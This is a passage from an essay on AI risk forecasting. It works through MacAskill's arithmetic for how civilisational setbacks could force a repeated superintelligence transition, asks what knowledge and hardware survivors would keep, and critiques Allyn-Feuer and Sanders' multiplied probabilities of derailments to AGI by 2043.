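A second setback could follow the first. If E is the total risk when any number of setbacks is possible, each setback returns people to the start, where they face E again:

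E = p + (1 − p)qE, so E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q)

With the same figures, E is 18.5 per cent, so the later rounds have little effect. They matter a great deal if setbacks are common. For example, E is about 29 per cent when q is 50 per cent.

MacAskill published this as a work in progress to get comments, and said he went from the basic idea to a draft in about a day by relying on AI wherever he could. The arithmetic is correct, but a reader raised a good objection to the assumption that the first and second attempts to control superintelligence have independent outcomes. The attempts may be more like flips of a coin with either two heads or two tails, which lands the same way every time even if nobody knows beforehand which kind it is. If ordinary research can solve the problem, people who have solved it once can probably solve it again, and the second attempt adds much less than 1.4 points.

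MacAskill suspects the second attempt would be more dangerous than the first, because he thinks present society is on track to handle AI unusually well. In one of his examples, the first attempt has a 5 per cent risk and the second 20 per cent. If q is 10 per cent, the second attempt adds about 2 percentage points of risk, or 40 per cent of the risk from the first.

His model concerns setbacks after superintelligence, whereas Hammond, Citrini and Kasirzadeh mostly describe breakdowns before it. A society that collapsed in 2035 without having built superintelligence would not have to repeat that transition, because it would never have made it. The collapse would replace one attempt with a later one. If s is the chance of such a collapse and r is the danger of the later attempt, the total risk, leaving aside the danger of the collapse itself, is:

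(1 − s)p + sr = p + s(r − p)

If r equals p, the collapse causes delay and suffering but doesn't change the risk from AI. With s at 10 per cent and p at 17 per cent, the total risk rises by 0.8 percentage points if r is 25 per cent and falls by 0.7 points if r is 10 per cent.

People who had lived through a collapse they blamed on AI might build it more carefully, or wait until they understood it better. But memories fade, and most countries were badly prepared for Covid-19 a century after the Spanish flu. The survivors might also be poorer, worse governed and more likely to fight. Hammond's scenario is worse than any of these, because AI development continues while the institutions that could control it decay.

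Dafoe's argument also doesn't rule out a slower setback. MacAskill imagines that people frightened by close calls ban advanced AI, while birth rates keep falling. Over centuries, key industries close for lack of workers, and by 2400 a few hundred million people live in societies that can no longer make advanced chips. A critic answers that groups with more children would gradually replace the others, so the population would recover. This is probably right in the long run, but several centuries could pass without frontier progress before then.

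### What survivors would still have

A second attempt would be much faster if people still had the computers, trained models and knowledge from the first, but MacAskill expects them to lose most of these. Consumer solid-state drives can start to lose data after a few years without power. Hard disks keep data for longer, but after decades of disuse their moving parts may need repair in a dust-free room. Chips fail, and any that still worked would need matching drivers and operating systems. Some software will not start without contacting a company's server, which might no longer exist.

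Unwritten skills could disappear even sooner. Millions of people know how to grow food on a small plot, so a catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of humanity would still leave many of them alive. Few people know which methods of making AI safe have failed and why, and they have written down only part of what they know.

One reason for optimism is that data is cheap to copy. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on an ordinary hard disk. People who valued it could keep many copies and move them to new disks before the old ones wore out. In MacAskill's scenario, where superintelligence already exists, they might also have its advice for the first decade or two, while the old hardware still ran. In that time they could find a longer-lasting way to store it and work out how to make or maintain just enough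 chips to keep it running.

Paper would not work for storing a large AI model. Even at one character per byte and 3,000 characters a page, a one-terabyte model would fill more than 300 million pages. But the main ideas for building such a model might fit into a small book, and good paper can last for centuries. GitHub, which hosts software projects, has stored copies of code in the Arctic on film meant to last at least 500 years, although readers would need fairly sophisticated equipment to use it.

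A collapse in the next few years would leave survivors with AI models that fall short of superintelligence. They could use a model from 2026 to learn how to make fertiliser or repair a generator, and to recover some of the knowledge of thousands of dead specialists. This would help them keep existing technology, but they would still need new chips and their own experiments to advance beyond it.

Which knowledge survives also matters. People who remembered how to build powerful AI but had forgotten how to control it might be in more danger than people who had forgotten both. However, some current safety methods closely resemble the methods that make models capable, so anyone who rediscovered how to make capable models would have a good chance of finding those safety methods too.

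Some readers of MacAskill's proposal thought he should worry less about losing a century and more about losing a decade. Ten-year setbacks are probably more common, and even one could force people to repeat the dangerous transition if it destroyed every safe superintelligence. A decade's delay before superintelligence would also leave society vulnerable to other disasters for longer. If the chance of a catastrophic setback is 0.2 per cent a year, ten extra years add about 2 percentage points to the total risk.

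### The odds of missing a deadline

A delay of ten years is also enough to make most forecasts of AI wrong. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, list ten conditions for having AI by 2043 that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of a human worker. Five of them are that a possible cause of delay does not hold development back past 2043. They estimate the probability of each of the ten conditions and multiply them to get 0.4 per cent.

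| Possible cause of delay | Chance of avoiding it | How they reached the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% | Governments are likely to react to lost jobs, unrest and threats to national security |
| AI itself | 90% | An expensive superintelligence might, for example, warn people to slow down |
| War | 70% | A 40% chance of severe war, and a 75% chance that it causes too long a delay |
| Pandemic | 90% | About 5% each for natural and engineered diseases |
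| Depression | 95% | About a 10% chance in 20 years, with half of depressions causing too long a delay |

They worry about war mainly because an invasion of Taiwan could stop most production of advanced AI chips for years. They think war would become more likely as AGI approached, because a country that expected to lose its exports and military standing might attack before it was too late. Their comments on depressions make the record of the 1930s somewhat less encouraging. Inventors kept working then, but American patent applications fell by more than 40 per cent and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s.

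The chance of avoiding all five derailments is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 38 per cent, which leaves a 62 per cent chance of at least one. The low forecast comes mainly from the other five conditions, on software, faster learning, running costs, robots and the supply of chips and power, which multiply to only about 1.1 per cent. Someone who was certain that society would stay peaceful and prosperous would still get a forecast close to 1 per cent from these figures.

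Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. For example, the chance of avoiding a depression should be the chance in a world that has already avoided war, heavy regulation and a pandemic. Depressions should be rarer in such a world, because wars and pandemics can cause them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that they have allowed for this, and they did raise the odds of war and regulation to reflect progress towards AGI. But they based the figure for depressions largely on how often depressions have happened, whether or not there was a war.

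How much this matters depends on how far the dangers overlap. Suppose the five figures are separate estimates, with 30, 10, 30, 10 and 5 per cent chances of derailment. The chance of any derailment would then range from 30 per cent, if the dangers overlapped as much as possible, to 85 per cent, if no two ever happened together. A breakdown caused by AI would probably involve a lot of overlap, since the same job losses could bring a slump, political restrictions and perhaps a war. None of the five rows covers a general failure of institutions.

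Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that if transformative AGI came by 2043, it would probably come near the end of the period. They advise anyone who expects it within five or ten years to reduce the derailment figures substantially. If the 62 per cent risk were spread evenly over 20 years, the risk over five years would be about 22 per cent (1 − 0.377^(5/20)). The real reduction could be smaller because, they say, war and regulation become more likely as AGI approaches.

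By late 2026 nothing on the list had caused a delay of years. OpenAI's pauses lasted only days or weeks, nothing suggests that the Texas audit or the helium shortage delayed a training run, and China had not invaded Taiwan. This suggests that small shocks don't cause long delays, but it is weak evidence about large ones, since a 62 per cent risk over 20 years is compatible with three quiet years at the start.

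A forecast of when AGI will arrive may not show how much disruption the forecaster expects. Suppose someone sees an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, expects it in 2050. The 2050 date excludes every future in which a collapse or a ban prevented AGI for the rest of the century. Those futures fall within the remaining 20 per cent, along with futures in which society kept functioning but building AGI proved too hard. The date could still be later because the forecaster allowed for a delay ending before 2100, but readers can't tell from the date alone whether that happened or how long a delay was assumed. A survey could find out by asking each forecaster for two dates, one assuming that a severe depression begins by 2030 and one assuming that it doesn't.
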